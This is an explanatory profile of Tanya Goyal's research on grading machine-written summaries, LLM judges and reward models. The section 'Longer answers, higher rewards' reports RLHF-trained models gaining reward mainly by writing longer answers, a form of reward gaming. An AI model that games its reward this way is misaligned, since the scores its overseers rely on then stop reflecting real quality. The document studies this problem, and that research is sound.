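# Tanya Goyal: from research on machine-written summaries at UT Austin to language model evaluation at Cornell

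## Education, early work and the problem of judging generated text

Tanya Goyal is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. She works in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and studies how to tell whether text written by a large language model is any good. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that writes text in reply to a prompt. Goyal's current interests, according to her website, include reliable evaluation of LLMs, their factuality, and how training data and alignment methods (training meant to make a model behave as people want) affect their behaviour. A summary is factual if the source text supports everything in it.

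Goyal's doctoral papers dealt mostly with errors in machine-written summaries. Since 2023 she has also worked on LLMs that grade other LLMs, and on the human preferences that developers use to train LLMs. Most of the papers have several authors, and students led many of them, so the findings are the work of teams.

In her curriculum vitae Goyal gives these posts and dates:

| Years | Place | Degree or post |
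|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | Indian Institute of Technology, Guwahati | BTech in mathematics and computing |
| 2015–2017 | Adobe Research, India | Member of technical staff |
| 2017–2022 | University of Texas at Austin | Master's in computer science |
| 2019–2023 | University of Texas at Austin | Doctorate in computer science, advised by Greg Durrett |
| 2023–2024 | Princeton University | Postdoctoral scholar, Princeton Language and Intelligence |
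| From autumn 2024 | Cornell University | Assistant professor of computer science |

While at UT Austin, Goyal spent summers as an intern at Amazon's A9 Labs (2018) and Salesforce Research (2021). Her dissertation on evaluating summaries won the department's Bert Kay award. Cornell announced her appointment about a year before she took it up. Women In Academia Report's *Cornell University Has Hired Three Women to Its Computer Science Faculty* (21 September 2023) lists her among 11 new members of the university's college of computing.

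### Documents at Adobe, crowd workers in Texas

At Adobe, Goyal built prototype predictive models for Document Cloud, its document service. Her time there led to twelve US patents, on subjects ranging from paywalls to the tone of personal messages. Some of the work concerned who in a company should be able to open a sensitive file. In *Preventing Inadvertent Information Disclosures via Automatic Security Policies*, Goyal, Mehta and Srinivasan (2017) trained a classifier on the sensitive content and access permissions of past documents to recommend permissions for new ones.

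The patent closest to her later research, *Classifying and ranking changes between document versions* (Goyal, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020), describes a system for comparing two versions of a document. Many authoring tools mark a changed capital letter and a deleted sentence in much the same way, so readers have to check every mark to find the ones that matter. The system separates factual changes, which insert, delete or modify information, from paraphrases, which swap in a synonym or reorder the words. It first pairs the sentences of the two versions. Fixed rules then sort the clearer cases using parts of speech and names, and a trained classifier handles the rest. The system can also rank the revised sentences by importance, taking into account the kind of change and the sentence's position in the document. Goyal mentored three of the co-inventors, Sachin Kelkar, Manas Agarwal and Jeenu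 Grover, as interns in the summer of 2016.

Early in her time at UT Austin, Goyal worked with Matthew Lease's group on another source of error, the people who label data. Researchers often pay strangers on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do small tasks, and some of these workers rush. To catch careless work, researchers usually plant questions with known answers or give the same task to several people and compare their answers. Both methods cost money, and new workers have no record to check.

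Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, tried to judge workers' answers from how they behaved during the task. Workers decided whether a web page was relevant to a search topic, and expert judgements from a public evaluation of search engines served as the right answers. Software logged clicks, scrolls, mouse movements, key presses, pasting and window switches as 106 workers completed 3,984 of these tasks. The team then trained models to predict from the log alone whether a worker's label matched the expert's. One model used totals and averages, such as the time spent on the task. Another used the order of events, such as a click followed by a scroll, and a third grouped logs with similar order and timing.

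Always guessing "correct" would have been right 65.6% of the time. The model that used the order of events reached 68.8% on workers who were not in its training data. That gain is small, but the standard method for estimating a worker's reliability needs past labels, so it could not make a personal estimate for these workers. For workers with past labels, the standard method scored 69.6%, and adding the behavioural data raised this to 70.3%.

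The predictions were more useful for combining labels. The team weighted each label by the model's confidence in it and dropped those with the lowest confidence. At the best cut-off, the combined labels agreed with the experts on 72.0% of pages, against 64.9% for a simple majority vote and 66.7% for an older statistical method that infers reliability from agreement among workers. The team also simulated a procedure that decided after each label whether to request another. It used 3,626 labels instead of the full 3,984, a 9% reduction, and accuracy was slightly higher (67.4% against 66.2%). But on the 94 cases cut down to exactly four labels each, the procedure used a fifth fewer labels and accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.5%.

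### Why generated text is hard to grade

A news article can have many good summaries, and two of them may have few words in common, so a program cannot check a summary against a single right answer as it can with a sum. Having people judge summaries is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the main summarisation contest of the time would take more than 3,000 hours.

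ROUGE was Lin's cheap substitute, a software package that compares a machine's summary with a reference summary written by a person and counts the overlap. Its basic score is a fraction:

ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words in the reference that also occur in the machine's summary) ÷ (all sequences of N words in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. If there are several references, ROUGE scores the summary against each and keeps the best result, which partly allows for the fact that good summaries can differ.

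Suppose the reference is "On Monday the council rejected the plan to close the town library", and a model writes "On Monday the council approved the plan to close the town library". Eleven of the twelve words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.92. Nine of the eleven word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.82. These are excellent scores for a summary that reverses the one important fact. A true summary, "Councillors voted on Monday to keep the town library open", would score only 0.50 and 0.27. In the Adobe patent's terms, the first summary contains a factual change and the second is a paraphrase, so ROUGE wrongly ranks the factual change above the paraphrase.

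Measured against "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. Lin used this example to argue for ROUGE-L, another score in the package, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.50. But it still gives the false summary in the library example a high score, because eleven of its twelve words are in the right order.

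Lin had limited evidence that ROUGE scores tracked human opinion. He compared each summarising system's average ROUGE score with the average score that human judges had given it. An average over dozens or hundreds of summaries can put systems in the right order even when many of the individual scores are inaccurate. The judges had been scoring coverage, meaning how much of a reference summary's content appeared in the machine's version, so a summary could score well and still include a false statement.

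Human graders disagree, sometimes because they are careless and sometimes because the question has more than one reasonable answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day, one brisk and one consoling. Both contain sensible advice, and two readers could reasonably prefer different ones. Even when judging only whether a web page was relevant to a search, the workers in the 2018 study differed from the experts about a third of the time. Their labels alone would not show how much of this came from haste and how much from honest differences of opinion.

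### Preferences, judges and rankings

People can often choose the better of two answers even when they cannot explain what makes an answer good. Much of the training and testing of LLMs now relies on these choices, and a small set of terms has developed to describe them.

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model preferred. The 2025 survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes large, high-quality collections as expensive and slow to build, particularly with human annotators.

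A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give an answer a score, which developers then use to train another model. The most common kind, as Lambert explains, uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, so the scores shift until the chosen answers tend to score higher. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. It also does not include the reason for the choice. If graders usually pick the warmer of two replies, warmer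 replies will score higher whether or not their advice is sound.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, developers start with a model that can follow instructions and fit a reward model to human preferences. They then repeatedly sample answers, score them, and adjust the language model towards answers that score higher.

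Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

An LLM judge, sometimes called an LLM evaluator, is a language model prompted to score another model's answer or choose the better of two. Developers use these judges in place of human graders and to produce preference data.

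Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation method, usually by comparing its judgments with people's, as Lin did with ROUGE. When the judgments are rankings, researchers often measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, note that open platforms like it have gained a reputation as trustworthy tests of LLMs.

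AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of one fixed reference model, so a new model needs only one comparison per prompt, however many models have already been tested.

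## Finding errors in machine-written summaries, 2019–2023

As a doctoral student at UT Austin, Goyal tried to mark the individual errors in machine-written summaries. The ROUGE metric gives a whole summary one score, which doesn't show an editor which words to change. Greg Durrett, her adviser, co-wrote all the papers discussed here. Junyi Jessy Li, of the university's linguistics department, co-wrote three of them, on how summarisers learn, coherence and GPT-3.

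### Checking one link at a time

Entailment models read two sentences and predict whether the second follows from the first. Researchers had begun using them to catch false summaries, but a verdict on a whole sentence does not locate the mistake. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, applied the same test to smaller pieces. Their method has four steps:

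1. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, splits the summary sentence into links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. The method ignores links that carry little meaning, such as those to articles and punctuation.
2. A pre-trained language model reads the source and the summary sentence together and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
3. For each link, a classifier takes the numbers for the two words and for the type of link, and estimates the probability that the source supports the relation between them.
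4. The average of these probabilities becomes the sentence's score.

The false summary in the library example reads "On Monday the council approved the plan to close the town library", but the source reports that the council rejected the plan. Of the six links that matter, the source supports "town–library", "close–library" and "plan–close", but not "council–approved", "approved–plan" or "Monday–approved", because the council approved nothing. A perfect classifier would score the supported links 1 and the others 0, so the summary would average 0.5, compared with its ROUGE-1 score of 0.92. All three unsupported links contain "approved", so the method also shows which word is wrong.

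Strictly, one unsupported link makes a sentence false. Goyal and Durrett tried scoring each sentence by its lowest link score, but found this very unstable and used the average instead. A long sentence with one unsupported link can therefore still score well.

Training the classifier required thousands of labelled links, and few people can judge a grammatical link in isolation, so the pair produced the labels automatically. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences, ranked from most to least probable. Links that also appeared in the original or in a trusted paraphrase counted as supported. New links in the three lowest-ranked versions counted as unsupported, except that those also found in the top version got no label. When the researchers labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 82% of the time.

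For the main test, they used 373 news sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary. The method scored the correct summary higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people. The best whole-sentence entailment model was only slightly behind at 82.0%, and a question-answering method did so 72.1% of the time. On a similar test with paraphrases, the method and the entailment model tied at 79.0%. The method also does not penalize omissions. It would give a high score to "In the morning" as a summary of "In the morning, he goes jogging", because the source supports everything in the summary.

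### Artificial errors and real ones

The automatic labels rested on the assumption that bad paraphrases resemble the mistakes summarisers make. Goyal and Durrett tested this assumption in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), using two standard collections of news summaries. CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles with summaries of a few sentences that borrow much of the article's wording. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest.

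The errors in the two collections were quite different. The pair read 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading summariser of the time, and found that 60% of the errors added material that was not in the article, while the rest garbled what was there. In the CNN/Daily Mail sample, only 14% of summaries had errors, and most of these came from merging sentences. One such summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

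The researchers then trained detectors on two kinds of artificial errors, the bad paraphrases from 2020 and good summaries altered by rules that, for instance, swapped names or inserted "not". These detectors were over 90% accurate on new artificial errors and about 75% accurate on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries, but little better than chance on XSum. The table gives accuracy on 500 XSum summaries, calculated so that always giving the same answer scores 50%.

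| Training data | Whole-sentence detector | Link-by-link detector |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries damaged by rule | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| Bad paraphrases | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| 2,000 summaries with errors marked by people | 65.6% | 78.7% |

The artificial sets were at least twenty times the size of the human-marked one. The link-by-link detector's lead in the bottom row came partly from its design, since a version trained only on true-or-false labels for whole summaries reached 70.9%. Training on the marks on individual words added the other eight points. But the human marks on XSum summaries were little help on CNN/Daily Mail, where the best detector trained on them scored 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for training on artificial errors.

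Goyal and Durrett also used the detector to train better summarisers. A summariser normally learns to predict every word of a reference summary. By a count the paper cites, 75% of XSum's references contain unsupported material, so the model learns to make things up. The pair changed the training objective to

L = Σ Mᵢ × log p(word i | article, earlier words)

where Mᵢ is 1 if the detector finds word i supported and 0 if it does not. The summariser still sees the unsupported words but gets no credit for predicting them. Seven people then judged summaries of 50 articles. They called 46.5% factual on average, up from 37.4% for ordinary training. That is a clear gain on a small sample, and it still left more than half the verdicts negative.

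Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, studied when summarisers pick up such habits by saving copies of the models at ten stages of training. On XSum, the factual error rate measured by the 2021 detector gradually rose during training, though the team had expected it to fall. The models learned early to copy from the article and only later to reproduce the unsupported details in the references. In one example, about a bomb hoax at a political office in Belfast, the model soon predicted "package", which was in the article, but took much longer to learn the unsupported word "Party". The team found that ignoring the words a model still predicted poorly late in training made XSum summaries substantially more factual.

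### Questions about summaries, and gaps in stories

The most popular factuality metrics of the period used question answering. A program picks a phrase in the summary, writes a question whose answer is that phrase, and tries to answer the question from the source article. If it finds a different answer, or none, the phrase may be wrong. Because the method checks one phrase at a time, researchers widely assumed that it could locate errors.

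Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that metrics based on question answering could not accurately locate errors in summaries. One summary mentioned someone who had collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", but the article mentioned only the labels, not the 15 years. To check the labels, the metric generated the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article did not answer that question, so the metric flagged the true phrase as false. In one set of faulty XSum summaries, 93% of a leading metric's questions included unsupported material in this way. A crude rule that flagged any content word missing from the article located errors better on all three test sets. Shorter questions included fewer errors from the summary but were often too vague to answer, and having people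 write the questions did not solve the problem.

A summary can also be accurate in every detail and still be incoherent. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) examines model-written summaries of books and films, mostly 35 to 40 sentences long. When crowd workers rated the coherence of whole book summaries from 1 to 5, they barely agreed (0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So the team had them read a few sentences at a time and mark specific faults, such as a character who appears without introduction, a reference to an unknown event, or an abrupt change of scene. Agreement on whether a passage had a coherence error rose to 0.69, though the workers still differed over which events needed more explanation. Each summary had about 30 coherence errors. A detector trained on the workers' marks beat detectors trained on artificial errors.

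### GPT-3 and the standard scores

In 2022 the leading news summarisers were fine-tuned models, which had extra training on thousands of article–summary pairs. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, could summarise from an instruction alone. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems:

- BRIO, a fine-tuned model with the best published scores on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.
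- T0, a model that follows prompts but had trained on many tasks, including those two collections.
- A version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, which had trained to follow instructions but not, as far as the team knew, on the standard summary collections.

The team gathered 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring and early summer of 2022, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They prompted it to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one. The BBC version of BRIO produced very poor output, such as a stray photo caption, for about 30% of articles, and the researchers replaced those summaries by hand with better attempts.

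Three crowd workers read the summaries of each article, Americans for CNN articles and Britons for BBC articles. They chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed, and explained their choices. The team deliberately did not define quality and asked the workers to pick what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows how often a majority of the workers chose each system as best or worst.

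| Articles | BRIO best / worst | T0 best / worst | GPT-3 best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36% / 24% | 8% / 67% | 58% / 9% |
| BBC | 20% / 56% | 30% / 29% | 57% / 15% |

GPT-3 won both comparisons by more than 20 points. Workers often criticized BRIO's summaries of BBC articles for misleading or incorrect statements, and complained that T0's summaries of CNN articles were short and full of irrelevant detail. Yet all three workers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of articles, and at least one preferred the runner-up for more than 60%. A majority vote hides these differences in what readers wanted from a summary.

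A second study tested summaries that focus on a person or organisation named in the article. For about 70% of the names, most raters preferred GPT-3's summary to that of CTRLSum, a fine-tuned model. GPT-3 was less reliable when the prompt asked about a general topic. When asked who was a defendant or under investigation in an article about Donald Trump, it wrongly included the FBI and the Department of Justice.

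BRIO got higher automatic scores than GPT-3, although readers had preferred GPT-3's summaries. On 500 CNN articles from a standard test set, ROUGE-L was 0.31 for BRIO and 0.25 for GPT-3, and on XSum it was 0.41 and 0.21. GPT-3 even scored lower than copying an article's first three sentences. Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when the gap was this wide, even if they doubted it over small differences. The articles were older than those in the human study, so comparing the two results requires assuming that readers would have liked GPT-3's summaries of them just as much. Goyal and colleagues saw no obvious difference in its summaries of the older articles.

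BRIO had learned to imitate the reference summaries and GPT-3 had not, so scores that measure similarity to the references favour BRIO. T0's results support this explanation, since it outscored GPT-3 on every collection except Newsroom, the only one of the four it had not trained on. The references were also a doubtful standard, because CNN's were bullet points that happened to accompany the articles, and nobody had shown that readers wanted summaries in that form.

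None of the tested scores that compare a summary only with its article ranked the systems as people did on both collections, though such scores should have avoided this problem. The link-by-link detector gave GPT-3 an average of 0.67 and BRIO 0.76 on CNN articles, although the team rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. On the BBC articles in XSum, it put GPT-3 well ahead. Across the collections, systems that rephrased more tended to score lower, and GPT-3 rephrased more than BRIO on CNN but less on XSum. Designers had used reference summaries as examples of good writing for some of these detectors and had tuned others on the mistakes of fine-tuned models.

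### Detectors tested on outdated summaries

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, asked whether published progress in detecting errors held up on recent summarisers. They pooled nine collections of summaries that people had checked for errors, and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest group came before the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs. Then came early Transformer models, and the newest group held fine-tuned models such as BART. For the 2023 version of the paper the team also tested prompts to ChatGPT. On CNN/Daily Mail, with 50% again the score for guessing, four of the detectors did as follows:

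| Detector | Oldest summarisers | Early Transformers | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Goyal and Durrett's link-by-link detector | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

The oldest systems wrote about 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries, and they made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. QAFactEval's accuracy averages about 76% when weighted by the size of each group, but it is only 61.6% on summaries from the newest systems. Tuning a detector to raise this average would mostly improve it on errors that summarisers had stopped making.

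XSum showed no such decline. QAFactEval did slightly better there on the newest summaries (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%), and ChatGPT did best on summaries from the early Transformers, so newer errors are not always harder to catch. The team also found 100 summaries that different collections had labelled differently, and corrected the labels by hand.

A detector of factual errors that passes its tests on old systems can mislead on new ones. If false summaries in the test data tend to repeat themselves or stray from the article's wording, the detector may have learned to spot those signs without checking any facts. When a new summariser writes fluently and rephrases freely, such a detector can miss false sentences and flag true ones. Even a detector with sound scores may need a new cut-off between "factual" and "not factual". Tang and colleagues found that the best cut-offs were consistently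 higher on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. They recommended testing detectors on the newest systems and updating the test sets as summarisers improve, which means paying people to check summaries again each time.

Their own collection had no summaries by LLMs such as GPT-3, leaving those to later work. The models in all these studies are now several generations old, so the percentages do not measure how well current models find errors in summaries.

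### The dissertation

Goyal's dissertation, *Fine-grained evaluation for text summarization*, received the Bert Kay award. According to Goyal's curriculum vitae, the award goes to one doctoral graduate a year.

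## LLM judges and reward models, 2023–2024

After Goyal finished the doctorate in 2023 and moved to Princeton, the research turned to different kinds of evaluators. At Texas, these had mostly been small models trained to spot errors in summaries. By 2023, developers were asking LLMs such as GPT-4 to compare answers, and were training new LLMs with reward models, which score answers according to learned human preferences. A metric's mistake puts a wrong number in a results table, while a reward model's mistake is learned by the LLM in training. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Sebastian Gehrmann of Bloomberg argues that metrics and reward models do the same job. The paper finds that researchers on the two mostly work separately and run into the same problems, such as scores that depend on a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers.

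Goyal worked on these problems with Danqi Chen's group at Princeton, with Prasann Singhal and Greg Durrett at UT Austin, and with Mohit Iyyer's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### LLMBar, a test for judges

Researchers had tested LLM judges mainly on randomly chosen pairs of answers with votes from crowd workers. People agreed with each other on only 66% of pairs in the AlpacaFarm collection and 63% in MT-Bench, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for any question with a yes-or-no answer. "Did you have lunch today?" was labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?", so a judge that chose the second would be marked wrong even though both questions fit the instruction.

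Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test called LLMBar from 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 ordinary pairs from existing preference collections, and rewrote or discarded any pair without an objectively better answer. In the other 319, the adversarial set, the wrong answer tends to look better. The team made the largest group of these, 134 pairs, as follows:

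1. For each instruction, a program finds a similar one in the same collection that asks for something different.
2. A weak model answers the original instruction. The collection's own answer to the similar instruction, usually better written, becomes the rival.
3. Four judges based on ChatGPT compare the two answers in both orders, which gives eight verdicts. The team drops the pair if most of the verdicts are right.
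4. The researchers check the surviving pairs by hand and correct or remove faulty ones.

One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct answer is just "96". The competing answer explains the method and gives the formula 6s², but never works out the number, because it was written for the question "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The weak model originally answered 144, which the researchers changed to 96.

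GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or a plausible but unhelpful answer for other adversarial pairs, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs themselves. To check the labels, co-authors who had not built the set judged a sample of 80 pairs, with two people per pair. They agreed on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall.

The table shows how often five LLM judges chose the right answer. The plain prompt asked only which answer was better. The improved prompt included three additions described below.

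| Judge | Ordinary, plain prompt | Ordinary, improved prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 86.5% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 62.5% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 76.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 82.5% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

ChatGPT's adversarial score is low partly because the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. But LLaMA 2 was not used in the filtering and did just as badly with the plain prompt. The judges had similar scores on three older test sets, so a developer would have seen little reason to pay 30 times as much for GPT-4 as for ChatGPT.

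The improved prompt gave the judge some rules, chiefly to put following the instruction ahead of detail and tone. It also had the judge list up to three questions that a good answer to the instruction should satisfy, then write its own answer for comparison. The rules alone raised GPT-4's adversarial accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%, most of the total gain, but ChatGPT's fell from 32.0% to 30.6%. Asking GPT-4 to reason before deciding, a popular technique, lowered its accuracy to 76.6% because the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer. Having it judge each pair of answers in both orders and then settle any contradiction made its verdicts more consistent but no more accurate.

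Writing an answer first helps most when the judge can do the task. On a separate set of base-9 sums, GPT-4 picked the correct answer 21.3% of the time when given only the rules, and 93.5% when it also had its own questions and answer. With the second prompt, it scored 55.6% when instructions set limits on wording, such as an exact number of words.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm. The better one, trained on human preferences, chose the right answer in 70% of ordinary pairs and 38% of adversarial ones. LLMBar tests only whether an answer follows a single instruction, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can spot false statements or assess a long conversation.

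### Longer answers, higher rewards

Models trained with RLHF, in which a reward model's scores steer the training, tend to write longer answers. Researchers had noticed this but largely dismissed it as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement came from length alone, using three collections of preference data:

- WebGPT holds people's choices between long answers to general questions.
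- Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred.
- RLCD contains replies in conversations. A model wrote both replies in each pair, with prompts that steered one of them to be worse.

The team trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, which maximizes

reward − λ × (drift from the starting model)

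The second term discourages the model from straying too far from how it wrote before. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. A token is a word or part of one. If the model had learned to write better answers of a given length, rewards would rise within bands.

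On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 within bands of similar length. The 0.02 figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. A larger λ kept the lengths closer together, but the share of the gain unrelated to length was still only 15%.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
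| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

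reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

One formula scores an answer by its length, giving 1 at the target length and 0.5 at half that length. Models trained with this formula beat the starting model about as often as models trained with a real reward model.

The verdicts in the last two rows came from LLM judges, which may be biased towards long answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers took eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons, although these answers were longer on average than those of the model trained for length. Singhal's team suspects that the drift penalty helped, since it discourages padding an answer with repetition and may push the model towards fuller description. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A win over the starting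 model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

The bias toward longer answers grew at each stage. WebGPT's human graders preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. To see how a small imbalance had such a large effect, the team tracked the reward model's confidence on every training pair. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. The pairs it learned easily were mostly ones in which graders preferred the longer answer, and its confident errors usually favored the longer answer, apparently because length was the easiest pattern to find in noisy data.

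Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the bias during RLHF and before it. During training, they increased λ, rescaled the rewards, subtracted points for length or skipped overlong answers. These changes often shortened the answers, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's and earned lower rewards than under normal training. Penalizing or skipping long answers often kept the reward from rising.

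Changing the preference data worked better in some cases. The team balanced each dataset so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting model wrote answers of 148 tokens that beat those of normal RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Another approach added pairs in which the losing answer came from a different question. This weakened the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but improved the final model only on Stack. Goyal returned to the choice of training pairs at Cornell with DCRM, a measure of how useful a pair is for training.

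### D2PO: keeping the reward model up to date

A reward model learns from answers that an LLM wrote before training. As training changes the LLM, its answers look less like those examples. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured a fixed reward model's accuracy against the true preferences during training and found that it generally declined, at some points to about 50%, the level of guessing. DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, has a related weakness because its pairs usually come from the starting model too.

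Collecting new preferences throughout training would solve this, at a price. D2PO makes a small number of new preferences go further by using them to update a discriminator, a model that judges which of two answers is better. The team used an ordinary reward model for this. The method runs as follows:

1. An initial set of 1,600 labelled pairs trains both the LLM and the discriminator.
2. The LLM writes two answers to a prompt, the discriminator picks the better one, and a DPO step trains the LLM on that pair. This repeats many times.
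3. At intervals, the method selects a few of the recent pairs, usually those to which the discriminator gave the closest scores, and sends them to a trusted annotator.
4. The annotator's labels update the discriminator, and the LLM trains on them as well.
5. The LLM goes back to writing answers, and the updated discriminator labels them.

During training on the artificial tasks, the discriminator labelled 16 to 32 times as many pairs as the annotator did. The discriminator is trained only on the annotator's labels, so its own labelling errors do not enter its training data. When the LLM acted as its own discriminator, training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on a third, but this version did best on the fourth.

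One of these tasks rewarded 50-word replies for using as many of 30 common words as possible. D2PO needed about 100 new preferences to reach a score that took 300 when the LLM learned only from the annotator's labels. It also did better on two other artificial tasks, but showed no clear advantage on arithmetic. In a more realistic test, with chat prompts and GPT-4 as the annotator, D2PO reached higher rewards than the alternatives with a limit of 500 new preferences, which cost $60.

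Most of the artificial tasks used a model with only 125 million parameters, and the chat tests used one with 7 billion. During training, the "true" preferences came from a formula, GPT-4 or another reward model, not from people. Fresh labels keep the discriminator's scores close to the annotator's preferences, so if the annotator prefers long answers, the discriminator will learn to score them higher. Higher rewards in the chat tests did not consistently lead to better results on AlpacaEval, which uses a separate LLM judge.

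### Judging summaries of whole books

With Iyyer's group, Goyal returned to summaries, now of entire books. Their first project, *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), dealt with coherence, as *SNaC* had at UT Austin. The team hired proofreaders to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books and sorted the 1,193 marks into eight types of error. They then prompted an LLM to look for the same types of error. A summary's BooookScore is the share of its sentences in which the LLM finds no errors. When people checked the marked errors, they accepted 78.2% of the LLM's and 79.7% of the proofreaders'. This check measures only false alarms, not how many errors the LLM or the proofreaders missed.

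Checking whether a book summary is true requires knowledge of the book, unlike judging its coherence, and few people will read a novel just to check a summary. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read books published in 2023 or 2024 for pleasure. Five LLMs summarized 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, with reasons and quotations. The annotation took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total. The readers rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral, an open model.

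The team then tested whether LLM judges could replace the readers. The readers had marked 654 claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful on seven of the books. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant claims a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Judge and evidence | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.31 | 0.17 |
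| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotations | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages found by a search program | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
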